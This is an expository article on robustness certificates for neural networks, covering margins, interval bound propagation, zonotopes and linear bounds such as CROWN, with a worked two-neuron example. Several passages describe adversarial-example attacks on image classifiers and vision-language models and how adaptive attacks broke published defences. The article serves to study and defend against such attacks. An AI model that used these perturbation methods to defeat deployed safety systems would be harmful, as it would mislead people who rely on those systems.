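# White-box robustness certificates for neural networks

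## What a white-box certificate proves

A neural network classifier takes an input such as an image, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. A robustness certificate is a proof that this prediction stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given one. The certificate is white-box if a program computes it from the network's weights and activation functions, and black-box if the program uses only the network's outputs on chosen inputs. Researchers became interested in such proofs because changes too small for a person to notice can alter an image classifier's prediction, and because many defences that had passed experimental tests later failed.

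### Adversarial perturbations

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the change to an image that would most increase a network's error. They found that a barely visible change could make the network misclassify the image, and that the same change could cause errors in a second network trained on different data. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered input is called an adversarial example.

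The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers computed the gradient of the network's error with respect to the pixels to find whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the error. They then changed every pixel by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, in the direction that increased the error. GoogLeNet labelled the new image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

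Their explanation is that tiny changes add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If every pixel value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by εmn. For illustration, with ε = 0.007, m = 0.01 and n = 150,000, the score rises by 10.5, although each pixel value contributes only 0.00007 on average. The problem persists in recent models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered photographs of celebrities by at most 8/255 of the pixel range, and four production vision-language models failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases.

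Testing a defence by attacking it and counting the predictions that survive can overstate its robustness, because the attack may have been weak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single machine learning conference, all supposedly secure against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of them made the gradient useless to attacks that follow it, for example by adding a processing step that has no derivative or by randomly changing the input. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replaced the processing step with a smooth approximation, or averaged the gradient over many random draws, and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

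Designers of defences then began to test them with adaptive attacks, which are built for the defence in question. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past thirteen published defences that their designers had tested this way. A more recent defence combines predictions from several layers of a network and several image resolutions. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images in ten classes, it kept about 62% accuracy against a standard suite of attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked a copy of the network that used a plain average instead of the defence's unusual voting rule, then tested the resulting images on the original. With some further tuning, the attack reduced accuracy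 to 11%.

The first version of that evaluation had a bug that let perturbations grow to ten times the permitted size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found it. Such errors are fairly easy to find because anyone can measure a perturbation and run the network on the perturbed image. There is no comparable check for the claim that no harmful perturbation exists. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and if each may move by up to 8 steps in either direction, there are about 10^3,780 images to try.

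Some experimental defences have lasted. Adversarial training, which trains the network on new adversarial examples generated throughout training, withstood the attacks of Athalye and his co-authors about as well as its inventors had claimed. Even so, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that one can say at most that a specific attack failed to change such a network's prediction. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still consider robustness to small perturbations largely unsolved.

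### The margin over a perturbation ball

To prove anything about all those images at once, one has to write the network down as a formula. The standard case is the feedforward ReLU network, in which each layer feeds the next and the only nonlinear step is ReLU(z) = max(0, z). In a notation close to that of Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, a network with L layers computes:

- h⁽⁰⁾ = x, the input;
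- z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾h⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾ for k = 1, …, L, where W⁽ᵏ⁾ is a matrix of weights and b⁽ᵏ⁾ a vector of constants;
- h⁽ᵏ⁾ = ReLU(z⁽ᵏ⁾) for k = 1, …, L − 1, entry by entry;
- f(x) = z⁽ᴸ⁾, the vector of class scores.

Each entry of a hidden layer is a neuron, with an input z and an output h.

The perturbation ball of radius ε around x is the set of all inputs x′ whose distance from x is at most ε. Distance is usually measured with the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single entry, so the ℓ∞ ball lets every pixel move by up to ε independently. For an input with two entries, this ball is a square. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary Euclidean distance, and its ball in two dimensions is a disc. The ℓ2 ball allows a few large changes or many small ones. Cohen and colleagues calculate that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 levels (the full range) to one pixel, 25 levels to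 each of 100 pixels, or 8 levels to each of 1,000.

Let c be the class that the network predicts at x. For every rival class j, the margin is

m_j(x′) = f_c(x′) − f_j(x′).

The prediction at x′ is still c as long as every margin m_j(x′) is positive. Certification therefore means showing that the minimum of m_j(x′) over the perturbation ball is positive for each rival class j.

The minimum margin over the ball is hard to find because the margin is not a convex function. A convex function curves only upwards, so a downhill search ends at its lowest point. A single ReLU is convex, but the next layer may multiply it by a negative weight, which turns its upward bend into a downward one. The margin of a whole network therefore consists of flat pieces that meet at both kinds of bend, and a downhill search can stop in one valley while a deeper one lies elsewhere in the ball. Deciding exactly whether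 the margin falls to zero or below anywhere in the ball is NP-complete.

To certify a prediction, a verifier (a program that tries to prove or refute a property of a network) needs only a positive lower bound on the minimum margin, not its exact value. If it proves that the margin is at least 0.1 throughout the ball, the prediction holds there, whether the true minimum is 0.1 or 3. A lower bound of −0.4 is inconclusive, because the true minimum may still be positive. Most white-box methods compute such lower bounds, and they differ in how close their bounds are to the true minimum and how much computation they need.

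The margin at any input an attack tries is an upper bound on the minimum margin, and a negative margin disproves robustness. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes the maximal safe radius of an input, the largest radius at which its prediction holds. A certificate gives a lower bound on that radius, and an adversarial example gives an upper bound.

### Soundness, completeness and accuracy

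A verifier is sound if it never certifies a prediction that changes for some input in the ball. Its certificates are proofs only if it is sound. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that never issues a certificate is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either certifies the prediction or shows that it is not robust. When a sound but incomplete verifier issues no certificate, the network may be fragile at that input or the bound may be too loose.

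Clean accuracy is the percentage of unperturbed test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the percentage that it classifies correctly and that the verifier also certifies at a stated radius. If a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and the verifier certifies 600 of those 900, its clean accuracy is 90% and its certified accuracy is 60%. If the best known attack within that radius changes the prediction on 250 of the 900, the true percentage of images that are both correctly classified and robust is between 60% and 65%. A certified accuracy means little without its norm and radius. It also depends on the verifier as well as the network, so a tighter verifier can raise it without any change to the weights.

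The term "white-box" also describes attackers who know the network's architecture and weights. A certificate holds against these attackers and those who know less, because it covers every input in the ball. The verifier needs the weights and a valid bounding rule for every operation in the network. Its proof applies only to those exact weights, so a retrained network needs a new one. Randomized smoothing predicts the class that a network returns most often under random noise. It yields certificates without access to the weights, but they hold only with high probability.

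### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate does not cover inputs outside the ball. Slightly rotating or shifting an image can move a dark edge onto a light background, which changes many pixels by a large amount and puts the result far beyond the usual radii. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that guarantees in the usual norms are unlikely to cover such changes. A certificate also applies to only one input, so each new image needs its own. Certified accuracy on a test set only estimates how often later images of the same kind will get one.

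Inputs inside the certified ball can need different labels, because a norm measures changes in an input's numbers, not in its meaning. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues studied a network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The network had a certified accuracy of 87% at ℓ∞ radius 0.4, where pixels run from 0 to 1. They altered digits within that radius until people read them as different digits. The network agreed with the human readers on only 12% of the examples made by hand and 60% of those from an automated search. The certificates were correct that the network's label would stay the same, but that stability was a fault when the digit itself had changed.

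The same researchers prove that building a distance measure that always agrees with human labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself. They chose MNIST because it was then the only image task on which networks withstood sizeable perturbations. The mismatch between distance and human labels matters less at smaller radii, since a change of 8/255 to a photograph is much less likely to turn one object into another. They expected the problem to reach other tasks once networks became robust at larger radii.

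A certificate does not show that the original prediction was right. A classifier that returns the same class for every input would receive a certificate for every input. Testers can catch its errors by checking the labels, but nobody has the labels when the classifier is in use. Cullen and colleagues stress that an adversarial example can also have a certificate, and they warn that certificates may offer "more security theater than actual security".

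If an incoming image has a certificate at radius ε, no attacker limited to changes of size ε has altered its prediction. Suppose an attacker moves an image of a cat by at most ε and changes the prediction from "cat" to "dog". The original image lies within ε of the altered one and has a different prediction, so a sound verifier cannot certify the altered image at radius ε, though it may certify it at a smaller radius. The certificate does not show whether the attacker was limited to changes of that size, or whether the network classified the original image correctly.

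### A small network to work through

The following network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes, and is small enough to check by hand:

- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2;
- h1 = max(0, z1) and h2 = max(0, z2);
- margin = h1 − h2 + 2.5.

One can think of the class scores as h1 + 2.5 and h2. At the given input (1, 0), z1 and z2 both equal 1 and the margin is 2.5. The allowed perturbations form the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around it, so x1 runs from 0 to 2 and x2 from −1 to 1.

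Over this square, the ReLU input z1 ranges from −1 at (0, −1) to 3 at (2, 1), and the other input, z2, ranges from −1 at (0, 1) to 3 at (2, −1). A ReLU neuron is unstable if its input can be negative or positive within the ball, so both neurons are unstable.

| Input (x1, x2) | z1 | z2 | h1 | h2 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
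| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| (2, −1) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4.5 |
| (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4.5 |

Even this margin is not convex. Along the top edge of the square, where x2 = 1, it is 3.5 at one end and 4.5 at the other. A convex function could be at most 4 at the midpoint, but the margin there is 4.5.

The lowest margin in the table is 0.5, and the margin is no lower anywhere in the square. ReLU never increases the gap between two numbers, so h1 and h2 differ by at most as much as z1 and z2 do. Since z1 and z2 differ by 2·x2, which is at most 2 in size, h1 − h2 is at least −2 and the margin is at least 0.5. The margin equals 0.5 at (1, −1) and all along the edge from there to (2, −1).

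The prediction at (1, 0) is therefore robust at radius 1. By the same argument, the minimum margin at radius ε is 2.5 − 2ε, which reaches zero at ε = 1.25. This argument works because the network is simple. A general verifier has to bound the margin mechanically, and to certify the prediction at radius 1, its lower bound must be less than 0.5 below the true minimum.

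## Interval bounds, layer by layer

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, starting from the perturbation ball and moving forward one layer at a time. The last step gives a lower bound on the margin. IBP is sound and requires very little computation, but on ordinarily trained networks its bounds are often too loose to certify robustness to more than tiny perturbations.

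### The propagation rules

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe the bounds on a layer as a box with centre μ and radius r, so that entry i lies between μᵢ − rᵢ and μᵢ + rᵢ. An ℓ∞ ball is already such a box, with the given input as its centre and ε as the radius of every entry. An affine layer z = Wh + b turns a box with centre μ and radius r into a box with

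- centre Wμ + b,
- radius |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights.

Each output is a weighted sum, so it is furthest from its centre when every input moves by its full radius in the direction of its weight's sign.

ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so the verifier only has to apply it to the two ends of each interval, which turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Evaluating the endpoints also works for any other increasing activation function, such as sigmoid or tanh.

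The margin is an affine function of the last hidden layer, so Gowal and colleagues bound it directly. This can give a tighter bound than bounding the two class scores separately and subtracting. Suppose the scores are 3h and 2h, with h between 0 and 1. The margin is 3h − 2h = h, which is never below 0, but separate bounds on the scores give a lower bound of 0 − 2 = −2.

IBP takes two matrix multiplications per layer, one for the centre and one for the radius, compared with one for ordinary evaluation. Bounding the network over a perturbation ball therefore takes about as much computation as classifying two images.

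In the small network from the previous section, the input box has centre (1, 0) and radius (1, 1). The calculation runs as follows:

- z1 and z2 both have centre 1 and radius 2, so each lies in [−1, 3];
- h1 and h2 each lie in [0, 3];
- the margin h1 − h2 + 2.5 lies between 0 − 3 + 2.5 = −0.5 and 3 − 0 + 2.5 = 5.5.

The lower bound is negative, so IBP fails to certify the prediction, although the true minimum is 0.5. Repeating the calculation for other radii shows that IBP certifies this input only at radii below 0.75, while the true limit is 1.25.

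### Why the bounds are loose

A margin of −0.5 would need h1 = 0 and h2 = 3, but no input in the square produces that pair. The only input with h2 = 3 is (2, −1), where h1 = 1. Both intervals are correct, but h1 and h2 depend on the same two inputs, so they cannot vary independently. The box ignores this and allows every combination of their values. The reachable pairs (z1, z2) fill a tilted square of area 8, and the box around it has area 16.

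This loss is called the dependency problem. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) show it with the expression x − x. For x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic subtracts [0, 1] from [0, 1] and returns [−1, 1], although x − x is always 0.

The error compounds with depth. To isolate the effect, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, consider a network without activation functions, in which L layers amount to multiplication by a single matrix. Over an input box of radius r, the outputs have

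- true radius |W⁽ᴸ⁾ ⋯ W⁽¹⁾| r,
- IBP radius |W⁽ᴸ⁾| ⋯ |W⁽¹⁾| r.

The true radius takes the absolute value after the multiplication, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. IBP prevents this cancellation by taking absolute values at every layer.

For example, the first layer of the small network maps (x1, x2) to (x1 + x2, x1 − x2), and applying it twice gives (2x1, 2x2). If the input radius is 1, the true radius after two such layers is 2, but the IBP radius is 4. After 20 layers, the true radius is 1,024 and the IBP radius is 1,048,576.

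Before training, a network's weights are random. A sum of n terms with random signs typically grows like √n, whereas the sum of their absolute values grows like n. Mao and colleagues define tightness as the ratio of the true radius to the IBP radius. They prove that, because of this difference in growth, the tightness of an untrained network falls polynomially with its width and exponentially with its depth. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) identifies exploding interval bounds as an obstacle to training on them and proposes different starting weights.

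Mao and colleagues also work out when IBP gives exact bounds. In a two-layer network without activations, each path runs from an input through one hidden neuron to an output and contributes the product of its two weights. IBP is exact for every box if and only if no two paths between the same input and output have contributions of opposite sign. Networks without negative weights meet this condition, but they can represent far fewer functions. When a network with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights meets the condition, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the product of its weight matrices can be chosen freely, which is 19 out of 100 for d = 10. The analysis also applies to ReLU networks for perturbations so small that no neuron switches on or off.

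Training on the interval bounds favors networks that satisfy such a condition, whereas ordinary training does not. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that methods of this kind currently give the best certified results.

### Zonotopes

A verifier can avoid much of the loss by recording which inputs each neuron depends on. It writes every quantity as a centre plus multiples of noise terms, each ranging from −1 to 1. Neurons that depend on the same input share its noise term. These expressions describe a zonotope, a convex shape symmetric about its centre. A box is a zonotope in which no two entries share a term.

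In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) applied zonotopes to neural networks. Their verifier, also called AI2, uses abstract interpretation, a program-analysis technique that runs a program on sets containing all its possible values instead of on single values. Zonotopes pass through affine layers exactly, because a weighted sum of expressions in the noise terms is another such expression. Only the activation functions need an approximation.

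AI2 handles a ReLU by cutting the zonotope where the neuron's input is zero, setting the neuron's value to zero in the negative part, and enclosing both parts in a new zonotope. The cut pieces are generally not zonotopes, so AI2 has to enlarge them, and joining them again is slow. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, replaced this procedure with a formula in their verifier DeepZ. If a neuron's input z ranges over [l, u] and never changes sign, its output is z or 0 and the formula is exact. If the neuron is unstable, DeepZ sets

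h = λz + β + βe, where λ = u/(u − l) and β = −ul/(2(u − l)),

and e is a new noise term. This confines h between two parallel lines of slope λ. The lower line passes through the origin, and the upper one meets the ReLU at both ends of the interval. Among the parallelograms that a zonotope can place around a ReLU, this one has the smallest area.

For the small network, x1 = 1 + e1 and x2 = e2, so:

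- z1 = 1 + e1 + e2 and z2 = 1 + e1 − e2;
- both range over [−1, 3], which gives λ = 0.75 and β = 0.375;
- h1 = 1.125 + 0.75e1 + 0.75e2 + 0.375e3;
- h2 = 1.125 + 0.75e1 − 0.75e2 + 0.375e4;
- margin = h1 − h2 + 2.5 = 2.5 + 1.5e2 + 0.375e3 − 0.375e4.

The term e1 cancels because raising x1 raises both neurons equally. The smallest possible margin is 2.5 − 1.5 − 0.375 − 0.375 = 0.25, so the zonotope certifies the prediction at radius 1.

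| Method | Lower bound on the margin at radius 1 | Certifies radii below |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| Zonotope | 0.25 | 1.11 |
| True minimum | 0.5 | 1.25 |

A zonotope can give a looser bound than IBP on a single neuron. For h1, the zonotope's range is [−0.75, 3] and IBP's is [0, 3], although a ReLU output cannot be negative. The zonotope's advantage appears when a later layer combines neurons that share terms.

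Gehr and colleagues compared boxes with zonotopes on an ordinarily trained MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons. The perturbations could brighten any pixel that was already within δ of full brightness. Ten images and six values of δ gave 60 properties to prove. AI2 proved 11 of them with boxes and 43 with zonotopes. On a CIFAR-10 network of the same shape, the gap was smaller, with 25 proved using boxes and 35 using zonotopes. AI2 can also postpone joining the pieces and carry up to 64 zonotopes at once, but this raised the MNIST total only from 43 to 45.

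Zonotopes take more computation than boxes because each unstable neuron adds a noise term that the verifier must propagate through every later layer. A larger perturbation ball makes more neurons unstable and so slows the verifier. Singh and colleagues nevertheless ran DeepZ on an MNIST network with 88,500 hidden neurons that had been trained to be certifiable. DeepZ certified 97% of their test cases at ℓ∞ radius 0.1, taking 133 seconds per case on average. On a smaller network trained the same way, the certified share fell from 97% at radius 0.1 to 37% at radius 0.3.

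### What intervals can certify in principle

Two networks can compute the same function and still get different interval bounds. For example, the function that equals 1 for x ≤ 0, falls linearly to 0 at x = 1, and stays at 0 after that can be computed as ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(−x) or as ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)). For x between −1 and 1, IBP bounds the first network's output by [−1, 2] and the second's by [0, 1], which is exact. So when IBP cannot certify a classifier, it may still be able to certify a different network that computes the same function.

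Baader and colleagues prove that ReLU networks with nearly exact IBP bounds can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region. For any tolerance δ > 0, there is a network whose IBP bounds on every box in the region lie within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum over that box. The theorem also applies to the margin of a trained classifier, since the margin is continuous.

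Their proof builds the network from pieces on which interval arithmetic makes almost no error. They cut the function's range into horizontal slices of height at most δ/2 and build a small network for each slice, whose output is close to 0 where the function lies below the slice and close to 1 where it lies above. A final clipping step keeps each network's interval bounds between 0 and 1, so no slice can contribute an error larger than its height.

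Each of these small networks is a sum of bumps, one for each fine-grid block on which the function lies above the slice. A bump equals 1 on its block and drops to 0 before the next grid points. If the function is clearly above the slice throughout a box, some bump covers the whole box, so IBP computes that bump's value as exactly 1, and clipping reduces the sum to exactly 1. If the function is clearly below the slice throughout the box, IBP computes every bump as exactly 0. Only slices near the function's minimum or maximum over the box, at most two at each end, can cause errors, and these errors total at most δ.

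The number of grid blocks grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this construction is impractical for image classifiers. In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) extend the theorem to other activation functions. They also prove that no efficient general procedure can construct such networks, even if intervals are replaced with a tighter kind of bound.

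The tolerance δ can be as small as one likes, but it cannot always be zero. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) give a counterexample using the points −2, 0 and 2 on a line. The classifier should give a positive output at 0 and a negative output at −2 and 2. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a perfect classifier would be robust at every radius below 1. Such a classifier is easy to build, but no ReLU network of any size or shape lets IBP certify all three points at all those radii.

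The function 1 − |x| classifies the points perfectly, and a network can compute it as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). For x between −a and a, its true minimum is 1 − a. IBP allows both ReLUs to equal a at once, although one of them is always zero, so it returns a lower bound of 1 − 2a. It therefore cannot certify the middle point at a radius of 0.5 or more.

A different network might reach 0.9 or 0.99, but the proof shows that none reaches every radius below 1. By continuity, a perfect classifier must output 0 at both −1 and 1. Its output rises between these points and then returns to 0, so the network has to combine quantities that changed in different ways. Interval arithmetic doesn't track how those quantities are related. Mirman and colleagues trace this loss of information back through the network, one operation at a time, and show that the IBP bounds for some interval strictly between −1 and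 1 contain 0. That interval fits inside a ball of radius less than 1 around the middle point, where IBP would have to prove that the output is positive.

Networks with a single hidden layer face a stricter limit. Suppose the network must output −1 and +1 alternately at the points 2, 4, 6 and so on, and IBP must certify every point at radius α, where α is at most 1. One hidden layer cannot do this for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, so at radius 0.5, nine points are already too many. An alternating function must turn repeatedly, and in such a network each turn requires a neuron that switches on or off. Neurons that switch on as x increases stay on for all larger x. Their slopes largely cancel in the function, but IBP adds the absolute values of those slopes when it computes the radius of the output interval. With enough points, the interval's radius at one end of the row exceeds the distance between the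 output and zero.

Mirman and colleagues think these limits explain the low certified accuracy of networks trained with IBP. The three-point theorem supports that view only weakly, because it requires certificates at every radius up to the one where neighbouring balls touch. If there is a gap between the balls, the theorem of Baader and colleagues guarantees that a suitable network exists. They point out that failing to find it then means the network was too small or the training was unsuccessful.

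### Recurrent models

A recurrent model processes a sequence, such as a text, one element at a time. It keeps a vector called the state and, in the simplest case, updates it by the rule hₜ = Tₜhₜ₋₁ + uₜ. The matrix Tₜ determines how much of the old state remains, and uₜ is the new contribution. A long text requires thousands of updates, so a small loss of precision in the bounds at each step can grow as it does in a very deep network. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, show that whether the loss grows this way depends on how well the shape of the bounding set suits the update.

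In Mamba, a sequence model whose state has a fixed size, Tₜ multiplies each entry of the state by its own factor between 0 and 1. Because these factors are never negative, there are no cancellations for IBP to miss, and the updates themselves add no error. But IBP's bounds on Tₜ and uₜ, which Mamba computes from the text, can still be very loose. On ordinarily trained models of this kind, IBP overstated the effect of a tiny perturbation on the margin by a factor of 508 to 178,000. As expected, that factor hardly changed when the added context grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens (words, in these models).

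Other models rotate the state. Xie and Alanwar give an example with two entries in which each update turns the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by about 15%, then adds an input that can vary by ε. The true state never moves further than 4.7ε from zero. But a rotated box needs a larger upright box around it, and this enlargement exceeds the shrinking, so the box grows by more than 20% at every step. After 50 steps its radius is about 22,700ε. A disc remains a disc when rotated, so it needs no such enlargement, and its radius also stays below 4.7ε.

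The same thing happened in two trained models with rotating states. With boxes, IBP overstated the effect of a perturbation by a factor of about 10^65, even without added context. With one disc for each rotating pair of entries, the factor was between 5,200 and 6,200 at every length.

LSTMs and GRUs, two older kinds of recurrent model, compute their update factors from the state itself. Xie and Alanwar perturbed a single word and measured how the largest radius they could certify changed with the word's distance from the end of the text. With boxes, the radius at 16 steps was about a ten-thousandth of its value for the last word, and at 128 steps IBP certified nothing. Zonotopes with up to 2,048 noise terms kept at least a tenth of the last word's radius on most texts, up to 128 steps for the GRU and 512 for the LSTM.

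For Mamba, zonotopes also gave certified radii 110 times as large as boxes did for the last word, and 30 times as large at a distance of 512. On a related model with fixed update factors, the advantage had almost disappeared at that distance, and the zonotope did worse than the box on about half of the texts or more. Each zonotope bound there took 34 to 110 times as much computation as a box bound. All these models were small, with two layers and a 64-entry state vector per word, and the perturbations changed the numbers that represent a word rather than substituting one word for another.

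## Linear bounds on the activation functions

Linear bound propagation encloses each activation function between two straight lines. It uses these lines to build a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin. The minimum of this function over the perturbation ball is easy to compute and is a lower bound on the margin. Unlike interval bounds, linear bounds let the effects of one input entry on several neurons cancel.

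### Two lines around a ReLU

Suppose the input z of a ReLU neuron lies between l and u throughout the ball. As with zonotopes, the neuron needs an approximation only if it is unstable, meaning l < 0 < u, because otherwise its output h is exactly z or 0.

The graph of an unstable ReLU runs flat from (l, 0) to the origin and then rises to (u, u). ReLU is convex, so the straight line between the two ends never lies below the graph:

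h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Any other line that is above the ReLU at both ends is also above this one in between, so this is the tightest upper line for every z.

For the lower line there are many good choices. At z = 0 the ReLU is 0, so the line cannot pass above the origin, and the best lines pass through it:

h ≥ αz, with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

This holds because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. With α = 1 the line is exact for positive inputs and too low for negative ones. With α = 0 it is the other way round.

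The two extreme lower lines, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, and the upper line form a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This triangle relaxation is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph over the interval. Linear bound propagation uses one lower line at a time, which makes the region somewhat larger but the calculation much simpler.

### Backward substitution

The margin is a linear function of the last hidden layer. Starting from there, the verifier works back towards the input:

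1. It checks the sign of each neuron's coefficient. If the coefficient is positive, a smaller h lowers the margin, so the verifier replaces h with the lower line αz. If the coefficient is negative, a larger h lowers the margin, so it replaces h with the upper line.
2. It replaces each z with its formula in terms of the previous layer and adds up the coefficients of each neuron there.
3. It repeats both steps until only the input entries are left.

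The result is a vector a and a constant d such that the margin at every x′ in the ball is at least a·x′ + d. At the given input x this linear function equals a·x + d, and a perturbation of size ε can lower it by at most ε‖a‖_q. For a ball in the ℓp norm, therefore,

minimum margin ≥ a·x + d − ε‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The ℓq norm is the dual norm of ℓp. For an ℓ∞ ball, every entry can move by the full ε in the harmful direction, so q = 1, and ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

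In the small network, z1 and z2 both lie in [−1, 3] at radius 1, so the upper line is 0.75z + 0.75. The margin is h1 − h2 + 2.5. Its coefficient for h1 is positive and its coefficient for h2 is negative, which gives:

- margin ≥ αz1 − (0.75z2 + 0.75) + 2.5;
- with z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, the right-hand side is (α − 0.75)x1 + (α + 0.75)x2 + 1.75;
- at the given input (1, 0), this equals α + 1;
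- the absolute coefficients sum to |α − 0.75| + α + 0.75;
- the lower bound is therefore 0.25 − |α − 0.75|.

Whether the proof succeeds depends on the slope α. A slope of 0.75 gives a lower bound of 0.25 on the margin, the highest any slope can give, and certifies the prediction. A slope of 1 gives a bound of exactly 0, which is inconclusive because the margin must be positive.

The same procedure works for the ℓ2 ball of radius 1, a disc inside the square. The neuron inputs then range only from about −0.41 to 2.41, and a slope of 1 gives a lower bound of 0.43.

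### Bounds on the hidden neurons

The verifier needs l and u for every hidden neuron before it can draw the lines. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, compute them by the same procedure, one layer at a time. In the first layer, z is a linear function of the input, so the closed formula gives its exact range. For a neuron in the second layer, the verifier treats z as if it were the network's output and substitutes back through the first layer. It does this once for the lower bound, then swaps the roles of the two lines and repeats it for the upper bound.

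Tighter values of l and u help in two ways. Fewer neurons are unstable, and those that remain unstable have smaller triangles.

Computing these hidden bounds takes most of the time. In a network with m layers of n neurons, moving the expressions for one layer's neurons back through one earlier layer means multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ operations. Layer k requires about k such steps, so the total grows as m²n³. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) gives this figure for its method, CROWN. Evaluating the network once takes about mn² operations, and IBP takes a constant multiple of that. For seven layers of 1,024 neurons, linear bounds therefore take as much computation as several thousand evaluations.

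### Choosing the lower slope

Fast-Lin, by Weng and colleagues, sets α = u/(u − l), the slope of the upper line, so the two lines are parallel. DeepZ uses the same pair of lines for its zonotopes. Because the slope does not depend on the sign of the coefficient, one set of input coefficients gives both the lower and the upper bound, which saves time.

CROWN chooses the slope that leaves the smallest area between the lower line and the ReLU. That area is

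((1 − α)u² + αl²)/2,

where the first term comes from positive inputs and the second from negative ones. It changes linearly with α, so the minimum is at one end of the range. CROWN uses α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise. DeepPoly, which the developers of DeepZ published in 2019, works in the same way. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, treat the CROWN and DeepPoly analyses as equivalent.

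In the small network, u = 3 and l = −1, so CROWN chooses a slope of 1:

| Lower slope at radius 1 | Area between line and ReLU | Lower bound on the margin | Certifies radii below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 (Fast-Lin) | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.11 |
| 1 (CROWN, DeepPoly) | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| True minimum | – | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The area between the lower line and the ReLU is a third as large for CROWN as for Fast-Lin, but CROWN gives a worse bound. The area measures only how well the line fits one neuron, not how the errors add up when the verifier combines neurons. With Fast-Lin's slope of 0.75, the two neurons' x1 terms cancel. With CROWN's slope of 1, a term 0.25x1 remains, so changing x1 can lower the bound. A slope of 0 gives the same result as IBP.

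On larger networks the area rule usually does better. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on ordinarily trained networks, using 100 test images and a randomly chosen rival class for each. Since l and u change with the radius, they used a binary search to find the largest radius that each method could certify. The average ℓ∞ radii and times per image on one processor core were:

| Network | Fast-Lin radius | CROWN radius | Fast-Lin time | CROWN time |
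|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 1.5 s | 3.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 9.0 s | 16.7 s |

CROWN's radii are 21% and 26% larger but take roughly twice as long to compute. They are still tiny; if pixel values run from 0 to 1, the CIFAR-10 radius is less than half of one intensity step in an 8-bit image.

Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lin's certified radius with the exact minimum distance on an MNIST network with two layers of 20 neurons, which was small enough for an exact verifier. On average, the nearest input that changed the prediction to the chosen rival class was at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.078, while Fast-Lin certified a radius of 0.031. A much slower method that used the full triangles reached only 0.032, so most of the shortfall came from the triangles and very little from the choice of lower slope.

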